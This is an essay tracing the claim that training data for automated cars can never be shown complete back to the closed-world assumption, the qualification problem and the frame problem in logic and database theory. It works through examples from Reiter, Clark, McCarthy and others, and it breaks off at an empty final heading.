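# The closed-world assumption, the qualification problem and the frame problem as roots of the claim that training data can never be shown complete

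## The claim that training data can never be shown complete

The open-world argument is that nobody can show a set of training data to be complete, because nobody can list every condition in which the trained system will have to work. Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. For the part of an automated car that recognises road signs, they are camera images that people have labelled. Safety engineers make the argument mostly about such cars. They call a public road an open context, meaning an environment that no one can fully specify at design time. Whoever approves the car would like to know that its training left out nothing important.

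Logicians and database theorists ran into similar trouble much earlier. In 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy presented the idea of the Advice Taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce a course of action that would reach its goal. Anyone who writes such sentences has to decide how many are enough. Under the closed-world assumption, a positive fact that cannot be derived from a database is false, whereas under the open-world assumption it is unknown. The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating everything that must hold for an action to succeed. The frame problem, in its technical form, is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate sentence for each thing it does not affect. Philosophers later used the same name for the wider question of how a reasoner can keep to what is relevant without first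 examining everything.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the open-world argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Whether a trained system behaves safely depends on certain conditions of its use, the relevant conditions.
2. The training data must cover every relevant condition.
3. Anyone who wants to show that the data do so must check them against a complete list of the relevant conditions.
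4. Nobody can have such a list.
5. Therefore nobody can show that the training data are complete.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone; the first two are there to give it a point.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first premise with a car that must stop at a kind of sign absent from its training images. The network fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. In ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in a car with no broken parts, such a sign is called a triggering condition, meaning that it sets off a weakness the network already had.

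*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also treats completeness as one of the dataset safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to the paper, the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, addresses integrity and correctness explicitly but completeness only partially or implicitly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines complete data as data that cover the intended operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. By this definition, data for a car designed only for motorways can be complete without covering mountain roads.

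Even so, "must cover" is too strong if it means that the car will fail wherever the data have a gap. Gaps make errors more likely, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that a network may correctly classify an image unlike any in its training set. A car that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a familiar one also still stops. The second premise is easier to defend as the claim that the developer has less reason to expect safe behaviour where the data have a gap.

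*SCOUT* (2025), a paper on measuring coverage, defines it as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible environmental conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. A degree has to be measured against a whole, so an engineer who reports that the data cover nine conditions in ten must already have a list of ten. But a dataset can also contain conditions that no list mentions. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations partly because the recordings pick up details that nobody specified. A dataset could therefore, in principle, be complete without a list. Someone would still have to give a reason for believing that it was, and statistics is the obvious place to look for one.

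The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which engineers assert in several strengths. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, claim that an open context has infinitely many characteristics and interactions, so no one can express them completely. Abrecht and colleagues call it "practically impossible" to determine all the relevant properties of the world. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), developers cannot foresee every situation, and some of the resulting uncertainty will always remain. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, kept enlarging their collections of test scenarios but reported no established method for deciding when they had enough. This last finding is much weaker than the claim that an open context has infinitely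 many characteristics, and it supports a different conclusion.

### Unfinished, unfinishable, or impossible to show finished

The claim that nobody has finished the list is about the list as it stands now, and one missing item is enough to prove it. For example, electric scooters are missing from many detection datasets because they came onto the market after engineers had decided what the datasets would contain. A detector trained on those datasets will generally mistake a scooter rider for a pedestrian. But engineers can fill this gap once somebody notices it.

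The claim that nobody can finish the list is far stronger. It means that any list anyone writes will omit some relevant condition. No number of examples can prove this, because once an omitted condition is identified, someone can add it to the list. A proof has to cover every possible list. Showing that there are infinitely many cases is not enough by itself, because a finite description can cover infinitely many cases. For example, "any speed below 50 kilometres an hour" covers infinitely many speeds.

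If nobody can finish the list, then nobody can show that it is finished, because nobody can show that a false claim is true. The reverse does not hold, because the list could be finished even if nobody could show that it was.

Someone buys an old house and wants to know who can get in. There are five keys, including ones the previous owners had cut for a cleaner, a neighbour and a son. The buyer might trace all five by telephoning people. The list would then be complete, but nothing in it would rule out a sixth key. Each further call that turns up nothing would make a sixth key less likely without excluding it. A sensible buyer changes the lock instead. If the new lock comes with three keys that no one can copy, the buyer can show that a list of three is complete.

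Whether anyone can show that a list is complete depends on the means of checking, and sometimes on whether someone has arranged the world to make checking easy. In *Ontological Analysis*, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2005) poses what he calls the completeness question: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? Sometimes the answer can be formally proved, for instance when the question is whether a formal design fulfils its requirements specification. Whether the specification was itself adequate is a different kind of question, and it may not be possible to prove the answer. In Ladkin's view, common methods of hazard analysis, in which a team works through a design looking for what might go wrong, cannot answer the completeness question.

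Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, finds it very odd that people claim "completeness is impossible" when hazard analysts spend much of their time discussing whether their analyses are complete. He advises analysts to state an objective criterion and then show that the analysis has found every possible hazard according to that criterion. This is sound, and it refutes the claim that completeness can't be shown in any sense. But it doesn't settle whether the criterion is the right one, which seems very similar to asking whether a specification is adequate. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, asks for something similar, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated, and to know which remain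 they need a list of types.

The open-world argument requires only that nobody can show the list is complete, not the stronger claim that nobody can complete it. An engineer who has a complete list but cannot tell that it is complete cannot use it to certify the data. The testimony in *In the Driver's Seat* is relevant to the weaker claim, but it concerns the methods practitioners have now, and the lack of a method in 2026 does not show that there will never be one.

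### Terms from logic

In his 1918 lectures *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone who had recorded every particular fact in the universe. He argued that the description would still be incomplete without the statement that these are all the particular facts there are. The house buyer with five keys is in the same position. A few terms from logic help explain exactly why this extra statement does not follow from the recorded facts.

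A predicate is an expression for a property or a relation, such as Fits(x, y), which means that key x fits lock y. Database theorists generally use "fact" to mean a sentence that applies a predicate to named things, such as Fits(K1, Door), whereas Russell used it for whatever in the world makes such a sentence true. A model of some sentences is an arrangement of objects, properties and relations in which all of those sentences are true. A house where K1 fits the door is a model of Fits(K1, Door), whether K1 is the only key or one of twenty-one. Sentences are consistent when they have at least one model. "K1 fits the door" and "K1 does not fit the door" are inconsistent because no model makes both true.

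Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the usual definition, that a collection of sentences A entails a sentence q if q is true in all models of A. For example, "Every key that fits the door opens it" and "K1 fits the door" together entail "K1 opens the door".

Now take the buyer's five facts, Fits(K1, Door) to Fits(K5, Door), and the closing statement:

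∀x (Fits(x, Door) → x = K1 ∨ x = K2 ∨ x = K3 ∨ x = K4 ∨ x = K5)

In words, the closing statement is that anything that fits the door is one of these five keys. The five facts do not entail it, because in a house with a sixth key that fits the door, all five are true and the closing statement is false. More facts of the same sort would not help, because for any finite number of them there is a model with one more key. The closing statement has to be added as a separate premise, a completeness assumption, and justified by something other than the entries on the list.

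Classical logic is also monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If A entails q and B contains all of A, then B also entails q, because every model of B is a model of A and q is true in every model of A. From "every key that fits the door opens it" and "K1 fits the door", it follows that K1 opens the door, and this still follows after the buyer learns that the bolt has rusted solid. People would withdraw the conclusion, and logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In a monotonic logic, the buyer can add that a rusted bolt keeps the door shut, but the old conclusion stays and the premises become inconsistent. This is why *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions.

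The remaining terms concern change. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, for example the state of everything at noon today. They add at once that the universe is too large for complete description, so that a reasoner only ever has some facts about a situation. A fluent is a property that can change between situations; formally it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. Raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. An action, such as opening a safe with a key, leads from one situation to another, and result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. A precondition is something that must hold beforehand if the action is to have its effect. Their rule for the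 safe has three:

has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, y) ∧ at(p, y, s) → open(y, result(p, opens(y, k), s))

If person p has key k, k fits safe y, and p is at y, then the safe is open after p performs the action of opening it with k. Having the key and being at the safe are fluents, so they take the situation s as an argument. Fitting does not, so under this rule it never changes. A bent key or a jammed hinge would be a counterexample.

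A claim about a trained system can take the same form. "The car stops at a stop sign" is true given certain conditions, such as that the lens is clean, no van hides the sign, and the sign resembles those in the training images. The open-world argument is about whether anyone could list all the conditions and know that the list was complete.

### Four views of the missing list

One view is that the people in charge may declare the list complete. Under the closed-world assumption in Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), for example, a clerk who finds no entry for a flight can conclude that there is no such flight. Another view is that no one can complete the list. McCarthy observed that however many requirements the rules for using a rowboat include, anyone can think of more. A third is that one can act by default, assuming that nothing stands in the way unless the known facts imply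 otherwise, and revising the plan when new facts arrive. A fourth is that coverage does not need a complete list and can use probability or learned knowledge instead. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the operating domain as an uncertain probability distribution over combinations of conditions and estimates how well a set of scenarios represents it.

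## Declaring a list complete: the closed-world assumption

The people who keep a database can declare that it leaves nothing out. Completeness is then an assumption they are responsible for, and they don't need to establish it by studying the entries. Reiter, who named the closed-world assumption, acknowledged that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, so anyone unsure about even one fact is not justified in adopting it. Reiter thought that most applications met this standard.

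### A school with four teachers

Reiter's example is a database about four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. It has four entries, where Teach(x, y) means that x teaches y:

Teach(a, A), Teach(b, B), Teach(c, C), Teach(a, B)

Suppose someone asks who does not teach B. Most people would see from the entries that a and b teach B, and answer "c and d". Under the open-world assumption, however, a teacher belongs in the answer only if the database entails that this teacher does not teach B. The four entries don't entail that about anybody, so the answer is the empty set, which does not imply that everyone teaches B.

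To get the expected answer by ordinary deduction, the school would have to add eight negative facts, one for each teacher-student pair not listed. Four teachers and three students make twelve pairs, and the entries cover four.

| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | teaches (entry) | teaches (entry) | does not teach (implied) |
| b | does not teach (implied) | teaches (entry) | does not teach (implied) |
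| c | does not teach (implied) | does not teach (implied) | teaches (entry) |
| d | does not teach (implied) | does not teach (implied) | does not teach (implied) |

Two of the eight negative facts concern B, and they give the answer {c, d}.

In a school of realistic size, with 50 teachers and 1,000 students who each have ten teachers, there are 10,000 positive facts about who teaches whom and 40,000 negative ones. Reiter proposed storing only the positive facts and treating any that are missing as false. Answering a question does not require writing out the negative facts either. Reiter showed that a large class of closed-world questions can be answered by looking up positive facts and combining the results with set operations. For example, to find who does not teach B, one takes the set of all teachers, {a, b, c, d}, and removes those who provably teach B, {a, b}, which leaves {c, d}.

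In a 1999 review, Tomasz Imielinski credited Reiter's paper with observing that queries in SQL, the standard database language, already treat the database as closed. He called the open and closed readings equally reasonable. That seems right for databases in general, though one reading may be plainly wrong for a particular database.

### What the rule adds

A ground atom is a predicate applied to named things, such as Teach(c, B), whether or not it is true. Given a database DB, Reiter's rule adds the negation of every ground atom that DB does not entail:

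CWA(DB) = DB ∪ {¬P(t) : P(t) is a ground atom and DB does not entail P(t)}

Here t stands for one or more names. The enlarged set is the closed-world completion of DB, and a closed-world answer is whatever follows from it by ordinary logic. The reasoning as a whole is non-monotonic, because if the school enters Teach(d, B), the completion no longer contains ¬Teach(d, B).

The closed-world rule denies an atom only if the database does not entail it, and a database can entail an atom it has no entry for. In another of Reiter's examples, an inventory records that the company Acme supplies the part p1 and that the widget w1 is a subpart of p1. Under one of its rules, whoever supplies a part supplies all its subparts. No entry pairs Acme with w1, but the database entails that Acme supplies w1, so the closed-world rule does not deny it.

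Whoever declares a database complete is also responsible for its choice of predicates, because that choice determines what a forgotten entry implies. Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, describe a firm with five orders, of which only order 1 is on time. The firm could enter Delay(2), Delay(3), Delay(4) and Delay(5), or it could save space by entering only OnTime(1) and using the closed-world rule to infer that the other four are late. They recommend using the simplest positive form for whatever is rare. If a clerk forgets to record anything about order 6, the database with Delay implies that the order is on time, while the database with OnTime implies that it is late.

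The rule can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database contains only this sentence:

P(a) ∨ P(b)

Suppose a school's database contains only the sentence P(a) ∨ P(b), which might mean that a or b has the key to the gym. The database entails neither P(a) nor P(b), so the closed-world assumption adds ¬P(a) and ¬P(b), and the three sentences together have no model. This happens even though the school's information is correct, because the assumption can't handle knowing that at least one of two statements is true without knowing which.

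Reiter found a large class of databases in which this cannot happen. A clause is a series of atoms and negated atoms joined by "or", and it is a Horn clause if at most one of its atoms is unnegated. The rule about subparts is a Horn clause:

¬Supplies(x, y) ∨ ¬Subpart(z, y) ∨ Supplies(x, z)

A Horn clause is a disjunction with at most one unnegated atom, so P(a) ∨ P(b) is not one. Reiter proved that if a database consists of Horn clauses and is consistent, its closed-world completion is also consistent. The proof can use only models that contain nothing but the named things, each described by the set of ground atoms true in it. For a consistent Horn database, the atoms common to all these sets form a model. They are also exactly the ground atoms that the database entails, so all the others can be false together. This fails for P(a) ∨ P(b), because one model makes only P(a) true and another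 makes only P(b) true. The two models have no atom in common, and the sentence is false if neither atom is true.

The computer scientist Jack Minker proposed a generalised closed-world assumption to deal with such cases. It relies on minimal models, which are models that would no longer satisfy the database if one or more of their true atoms were made false. McCarthy's circumscription, which is equivalent to closed-world reasoning in some databases, also relies on them. Under Minker's rule, an atom can be assumed false only if it is false in every minimal model. P(a) ∨ P(b) has two minimal models, one in which only P(a) is true and one in which only P(b) is true, so neither atom can be assumed false. If c is a third name, P(c) is false in both models and can be assumed false. The school can then conclude that c does not have the key while leaving open whether a or b does.

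As Suchenek and Sunderraman explain, Minker's rule still fails for some statements that contain "or". In both minimal models, exactly one of a and b has the key, but the rule leaves open the possibility that both have it. Suchenek later modified the rule to close this gap.

### Objects, names and failed proofs

The answer {c, d} depends on two assumptions besides the closed-world rule. One is domain closure, the assumption that the only individuals are those the database names. If the school also employs a supply teacher who is missing from the database and does not teach B, the answer is too short. The other is the unique names assumption, that different names stand for different individuals. If b and d are the maiden and married names of one person, then d teaches B after all. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) lists both assumptions alongside the closed-world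 assumption, which he calls by far the hardest to formalise.

Domain closure is the assumption that matters most to the house buyer with five keys. If another key is named K6, the closed-world rule yields ¬Fits(K6, Door). But the rule negates only ground atoms, which refer to objects by name, so it yields nothing about a key that nobody has named. To conclude that only the five keys fit, the buyer must also assume that every key has a name.

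A different treatment of negation comes from programming. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, studied programs that infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. The programming language Prolog handles negation in this way. Clark justified the rule by means of a completed database, which he took to be implicit in the original one. The teaching database gives two sufficient conditions for teaching B, being a and being b. The completed database turns them into a definition:

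∀x (Teach(x, B) ↔ x = a ∨ x = b)

In words, someone teaches B if and only if that person is a or b. Clark also added equality axioms to ensure that a, b, c and d are different people. Together, these imply in classical logic that c does not teach B. The "only if" half has the same form as the house buyer's closing statement, and it also covers teachers without names.

Clark showed that every negative fact the rule yields follows from the completed database. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn clause programs. If the completed program entails that an atom is false, the attempt to prove the atom fails after finitely many steps. "Completeness" in their title describes the inference rule, not whether the school has entered all its lessons. Clark's view that the completed database is implicit in the original amounts to a claim about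 what people mean when they write databases. It is often correct, but people can mean a list to be complete and still leave something out.

Clark's rule and Reiter's can give different results. If the only rule about P is that P holds if P holds, a program that tries to prove P loops forever without failing, so it never infers "not P". Reiter's rule makes P false because the database does not entail P.

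### Why the entries cannot show that they are complete

The house buyer's five facts did not entail that there was no sixth key. Similarly, no list of positive facts entails that the list is complete, and the proof is short.

Suppose a database D contains only positive facts and omits P(c), where c is not another name for something D already lists under P. Adding P(c) to D is consistent, because both are true in a model where every predicate applies to everything. In the school, this would mean that every teacher teaches every student and every student teaches every teacher. The facts in D and P(c) are all true in this model because each of them only applies a predicate to something.

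Since ¬P(c) is false in this model, D does not entail it. But the statement that D lists everything with the property P implies ¬P(c). D therefore cannot entail that the list is complete.

Adding rules to D does not help if they yield only more positive facts, since such rules are also true in the absurd arrangement. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the general result that a set of definite clauses (clauses with exactly one unnegated atom) never entails the negation of an atom. The main conclusion holds even for a database that contains every ground atom, because there may still be something besides the named things it covers.

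Suppose a college wants to cancel the courses in which nobody has enrolled. A later section of the textbook, also titled *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, points out that definite clauses alone cannot define an empty course, because the database always has a model in which every course has a student. A college that cancels a course because the register lists no students for it is assuming that the register is complete.

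A list's completeness can follow from a premise that limits how many entries there can be. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, give the example of a birthplace. Everyone has only one, so a database that lists one for the physicist Marie Curie has no others to add. A known total also sets a limit. If there have been 218 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics and the database correctly lists 218, no winner is missing. In both cases the limit comes from knowledge about births or prizes, and no number of entries could establish it.

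### When someone has a warrant

Reiter's airline clerk has good reason to take a missing entry to mean that there is no such flight. The airline largely determines which flights exist when it draws up its timetable, so if it never scheduled a flight, there was no scheduled flight to overlook. The clerk's copy of the timetable may be out of date or contain typing errors, but the airline can find and correct these problems.

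Many institutional records can be treated as complete. Razniewski and colleagues mention records of a company's employees, the members of professional sports leagues, and students. Students have to complete a formal sign-up process, so a college rarely has students who are missing from its records.

An engineer who lists road hazards doesn't control which hazards occur, whereas an airline decides which flights it runs. If the engineer leaves fallen ladders off the list, ladders will still fall onto the road. The engineer could apply the closed-world rule and conclude that the list includes every hazard. That reasoning would have the same form as the airline clerk's, but the conclusion would be false.

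A carmaker does have authority over part of the problem. It can decide that an automated car will drive only on motorways and only by day, and it can build the car so that it refuses to do anything else. The list of permitted kinds of road is then about as complete as a timetable. What lies on those roads remains outside the maker's control. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of a "closed world", usually for a setting in which a classifier meets only the classes in its training data.)

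The best argument for declaring a list complete is that someone has to act, and a declaration makes clear who is responsible if the list turns out to be wrong. It also takes far less work than recording every negative fact. This argument holds when the person making the declaration controls the domain or has checked it. Otherwise, the declaration assigns responsibility without giving anyone a reason to believe the list. For example, an engineer who signs a statement that a hazard list is complete can be blamed after an accident, but the signature isn't evidence that the list includes every hazard.

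### Closing part of a database

A database can be closed in part, and Razniewski and colleagues regard closing all of it or none of it as extreme positions. Under the open-world assumption, a query to a database of positive facts can never be answered "no". The closed-world assumption sometimes gives "no" when the right answer is "yes". Their sample entry for Curie lists Polish citizenship and the Nobel Prize in Physics but omits her French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a closed-world reader would conclude that she never had either.

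In *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (1986), Motro proposed that databases should store statements about which of their parts are complete. In the paper's example, a table of music recordings can cover every recording in the current catalogues, but nobody can expect a table of composers to include every composer who ever lived, since many were unknown outside their own small circles. Whether a table is complete also depends on its purpose. The table of composers may well be complete if it is only meant to cover those whose works the Los Angeles Philharmonic played this season.

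Motro's system compares each question with the stored statements. Suppose one statement is that the database contains all recordings on the CBS label. A request for all CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony then has a complete answer, because these are a subset of the label's recordings. If the statements instead cover works by French and German composers, a request for all opera recordings gets a partly complete answer, and the system can report which composers it is complete for. When an answer is empty and the relevant part of the database is complete, the user learns that no such recording exists. Otherwise, the user learns only that the database doesn't have one.

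These statements are still declarations, and they are only as reliable as the knowledge of the person who enters them. A planning program can sometimes acquire such knowledge for itself. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner for a software robot that worked in the Unix operating system. The planner kept one store of facts and another of statements about where those facts were complete, called local closed-world information.

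The Unix command "ls -a" lists all the files in a directory. If the robot runs it on the directory /tex and gets back paper.tex and proofs.tex, it stores both facts and a statement that it has every file in /tex. When it is later asked whether foo is in /tex, it looks for foo among the stored facts. If foo is not there, it answers "false" if it has a statement of completeness that covers the question, and "unknown" otherwise. Golden and colleagues stress that the robot has not assumed a closed world here, because its action gave it closed-world information.

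The planner can treat the list as complete because its designers know how the command works. Plain "ls" leaves out files whose names begin with a dot, while "ls -a" includes them. If a directory holds only paper.tex and proofs.tex, both commands report these two files, but only "ls -a" justifies the conclusion that there are no others, so the file names alone can't show that the list is complete.

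The robot can also lose complete knowledge. If it knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length. If it moves a new file in, it may not know the new file's length. Moving a file out does no harm, because the robot still knows the lengths of the rest. All this assumes that no hidden outside events change the directory. If another user saves a file there a minute after the robot has looked, the statement of completeness is false and the robot has no record of the change. On a road, other people make such changes all the time.

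The method worked well within Unix. In a test of 22 problems, 13 of them solvable, the robot executed 55 steps in 109 seconds of processor time with statements of completeness, and 724 steps in 966 seconds without them. Much of the saving came from not looking for the same thing twice. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas later gave a more general but still tractable inference method in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*. They think most realistic robotics generally needs the open-world assumption, with closure added locally.

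Large public knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, are harder to close, because no single action lists everything in the world that belongs in them. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparing the available knowledge base K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, which contains every true statement about the domain. For a selection σ, such as "all awards won by Marie Curie", K is complete if it gives the same result as the ideal:

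σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

If K is incomplete, its recall is the number of statements it gives divided by the number the ideal gives. If K records 2 of 37 actual awards, its recall is about 5.4 per cent. The figure of 37 has to come from a source other than K.

An unknown total can sometimes be estimated. The survey explains the method biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches and marks 7 fish, puts them back, and finds the next day that 40 per cent of a new catch have marks. If marked fish are as common in the pond as in the catch, there are about 17 fish in all, close to the 18 in the survey's example. The same method works for a knowledge base only if the new sample comes from the world and not from the knowledge base itself. For Wikidata, researchers treated each edit as a new sample from the world, and their estimates approached the true number for five of the eight classes they tested. Such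 estimates are useful evidence of how much is missing, but they depend on the samples being roughly random, and they do not identify the missing items.

Some lists have no definite total to estimate. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks and eating chocolate also count as his hobbies. Razniewski and colleagues conclude that an ideal knowledge base makes sense only for well-defined classes, such as the member states of the United Nations or the mountains above 1,000 metres in a given country. Road hazards seem closer to hobbies. Whether a puddle is dangerous depends on the car's speed, and a plastic bag is a hazard mainly to a car that brakes for it. No one can declare a list of hazards complete until someone has decided what would count as an omission.

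## Conditions that can always be added: the qualification problem

An airline can declare its timetable complete because it decides which flights there will be, but nobody has that control over what can go wrong when someone rows across a river or telephones a friend. McCarthy came to think that a rule about such an action could not practically list every condition for its success, and in 1977 he called this the qualification problem. The argument for it relies largely on brief stories about cars, telephones and boats.

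### A drive to the airport

McCarthy's example at the 1958 symposium in Teddington, England, was a plan for getting to an airport. The traveller is at a desk at home, the car is also at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. The traveller can walk anywhere within the home and drive anywhere within the county. From these premises and some general rules about travel, McCarthy derived do(go(desk, car, walking)), an instruction to walk from the desk to the car.

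In *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed record of the debate that followed, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a colleague's proposed Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He denied that the conclusion followed from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. The premises also left out time, although the right decision depends on when the traveller has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes. Bar-Hillel thought the argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex to be sound.

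Bar-Hillel's main question was how a machine with millions of stored facts would choose which ones to use as premises. He did not think there "could possibly exist" a program that would, for any problem, divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. This claim is close to what philosophers later called the frame problem. The taxi and the missing clock illustrate a different difficulty, that a plan can depend on things its premises never mention.

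McCarthy replied that the example was meant for thinking about kinds of reasoning and was never a practical problem for a program to solve. Practical problems would need a more complex model, but he expected the extra complexity to be easy to handle once the conceptual difficulties of the simple model had been solved. He said of the deduction itself that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed."

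One of the premises is that a person with a car can drive anywhere in the county. If the battery is flat, that premise is false, and a program that reasons from it without a logical mistake will still produce a plan that fails because the car won't start. The obvious repair is to add the condition that the battery is charged.

### Seven ways to miss a telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes tried this kind of repair in 1969 on a plan for a telephone call. Person p wants to talk to person q, looks up q's number in the telephone book and dials it. One of their rules covers looking up the number. If p has the book and q is listed in it, then after looking q up, p has the right idea of q's number. Another rule covers dialling:

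at(q, home(q), s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ telephone(x) → in-conversation(p, q, result(p, dial(phone-number(q)), s))

In words, if q is at home in situation s and p has a telephone, then p and q are in conversation after p dials q's number. McCarthy and Hayes then list seven things that could go wrong, each of which requires another condition in one of the two rules.

| What may go wrong | Condition to add | Rule |
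|---|---|---|
| The page with q's number is missing | The page is in the book | Looking up |
| p is blind | p can see | Looking up |
| Someone has inked out the number | The number is legible | Looking up |
| The telephone company made a mistake in the entry | The entry is correct | Looking up |
| q got the telephone only recently | The book is recent enough | Looking up |
| The telephone system is out of order | The system works | Dialling |
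| q is suddenly incapacitated | q can answer | Dialling |

The rule for looking up a number grows from two conditions to seven, although the one about the age of the book may repeat the existing condition that q is listed. The rule for dialling grows from three conditions to five:

at(q, home(q), s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ telephone(x) ∧ ¬kaput(Phone-system, s) ∧ ¬incapacitated(q, s) → in-conversation(p, q, result(p, dial(phone-number(q)), s))

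Even this rule is not quite right. Its conditions describe situation s, in which p starts to dial, but q may be well in s and then collapse on the way to the telephone. To exclude that, the rule would need a condition about everything that happens until q answers. The call also fails if q is already talking to somebody else. McCarthy and Hayes remark that one can think of "as many additional difficulties as we wish", and conclude that it is impractical to exclude each one separately. They suggest writing instead that dialling normally leads to a conversation, an idea they describe as very tentative.

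A longer rule is more accurate but harder to use, because in classical logic a program can apply a rule only after establishing all the rule's conditions. The short rule requires p to know that q is at home and that there is a telephone to hand. The longer rule also requires p to know that the telephone system works and that q is well enough to answer, which p could most easily find out by ringing q.

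Exceptions can have exceptions too. A blind caller, for example, can ask a friend to read out the number. In *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith give an example with toy blocks. A robot cannot move block A to where block B stands, so the rule for moving blocks must require an empty destination. But if A and B are joined, B moves along with A and is no longer in the way, so that requirement needs an exception for joined blocks. If a third block, C, stands where B would have to go, the move fails, so the exception needs an exception.

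The number of separate obstacles also grows quickly. Among n unconnected blocks, each block has n − 1 places it cannot go because another block is there, which makes n(n − 1) obstacles. For 100 blocks, that is 9,900. Yet a single constraint, that no two objects can be in the same place at once, accounts for all of them. Ginsberg and Smith propose deriving obstacles from general constraints like this one instead of listing them one by one. Someone still has to decide which constraints can block which actions, because a strong enough robot arm might knock the other block aside.

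### The rowboat and the sea monster

The name "qualification problem" comes from McCarthy (1977), *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, which illustrates it with a piece of common knowledge about boats. If some things enter a boat at one point on the shore, the boat travels to another point and the things get out, then they will be at that other point. McCarthy calls this too rigid to be true, since a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. Conditions about leaks and oars can be added, but a critic may then demand another, such as that no passing hawk drop a cow turd squarely onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

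Three years later, McCarthy gave the problem its best-known wording in his paper on circumscription. He wrote that fully representing the conditions for an action's success would require "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications". A rowboat, for example, needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Many more conditions could be added, until the rules became "almost impossible to apply", and people would still think of others.

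"Impractical" refers to the labour of writing all this down. "Implausible" presumably means that people's knowledge of boats can't take this form. McCarthy had made a similar point in his reply to Bar-Hillel, where he explained why the airport example had no premise that one can drive from home to the airport. Giving a machine such a premise for every pair of places in the county would be cheating, because people do not remember all those sentences.

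McCarthy's longest example starts from a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the missionaries are outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals there will eat them. The computer scientist Saul Amarel represented each stage of the puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. If one missionary and one cannibal cross first, the next stage is 220, and the whole party can get across in eleven crossings. In this representation a boat cannot leak, because only the three numbers can change.

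McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle, in English, to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If the setter excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, or suggests that the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. The setter gives up and explains the intended solution. The solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Once the setter has dealt with that, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

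Strictly, only the leak, the oars and the monster are qualifications, because they are obstacles to crossing by boat, whereas the bridge and the helicopter are other ways to cross. The solver finds both kinds by looking for something the text leaves open. McCarthy thought it would again be cheating to add a sentence saying that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. People solve the puzzle without being told this, and McCarthy proposed circumscription as a way to reach the same conclusion they do.

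The puzzle's setter has some of the airline's authority. By convention, a puzzle contains only the objects it mentions and those that follow from it and from common knowledge, so a solver who brings in a helicopter breaks the rules. McCarthy points out that this convention does not apply outside puzzles. Someone who met these six people beside a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and might go looking for one.

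McCarthy also suspected that the frame problem was part of the qualification problem. *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), a set of working notes from his files, describes the qualification problem as an elephant and the frame problem as perhaps its left ear. According to the notes, Hayes thought the frame problem was separate and easier.

### Where the potato comes from

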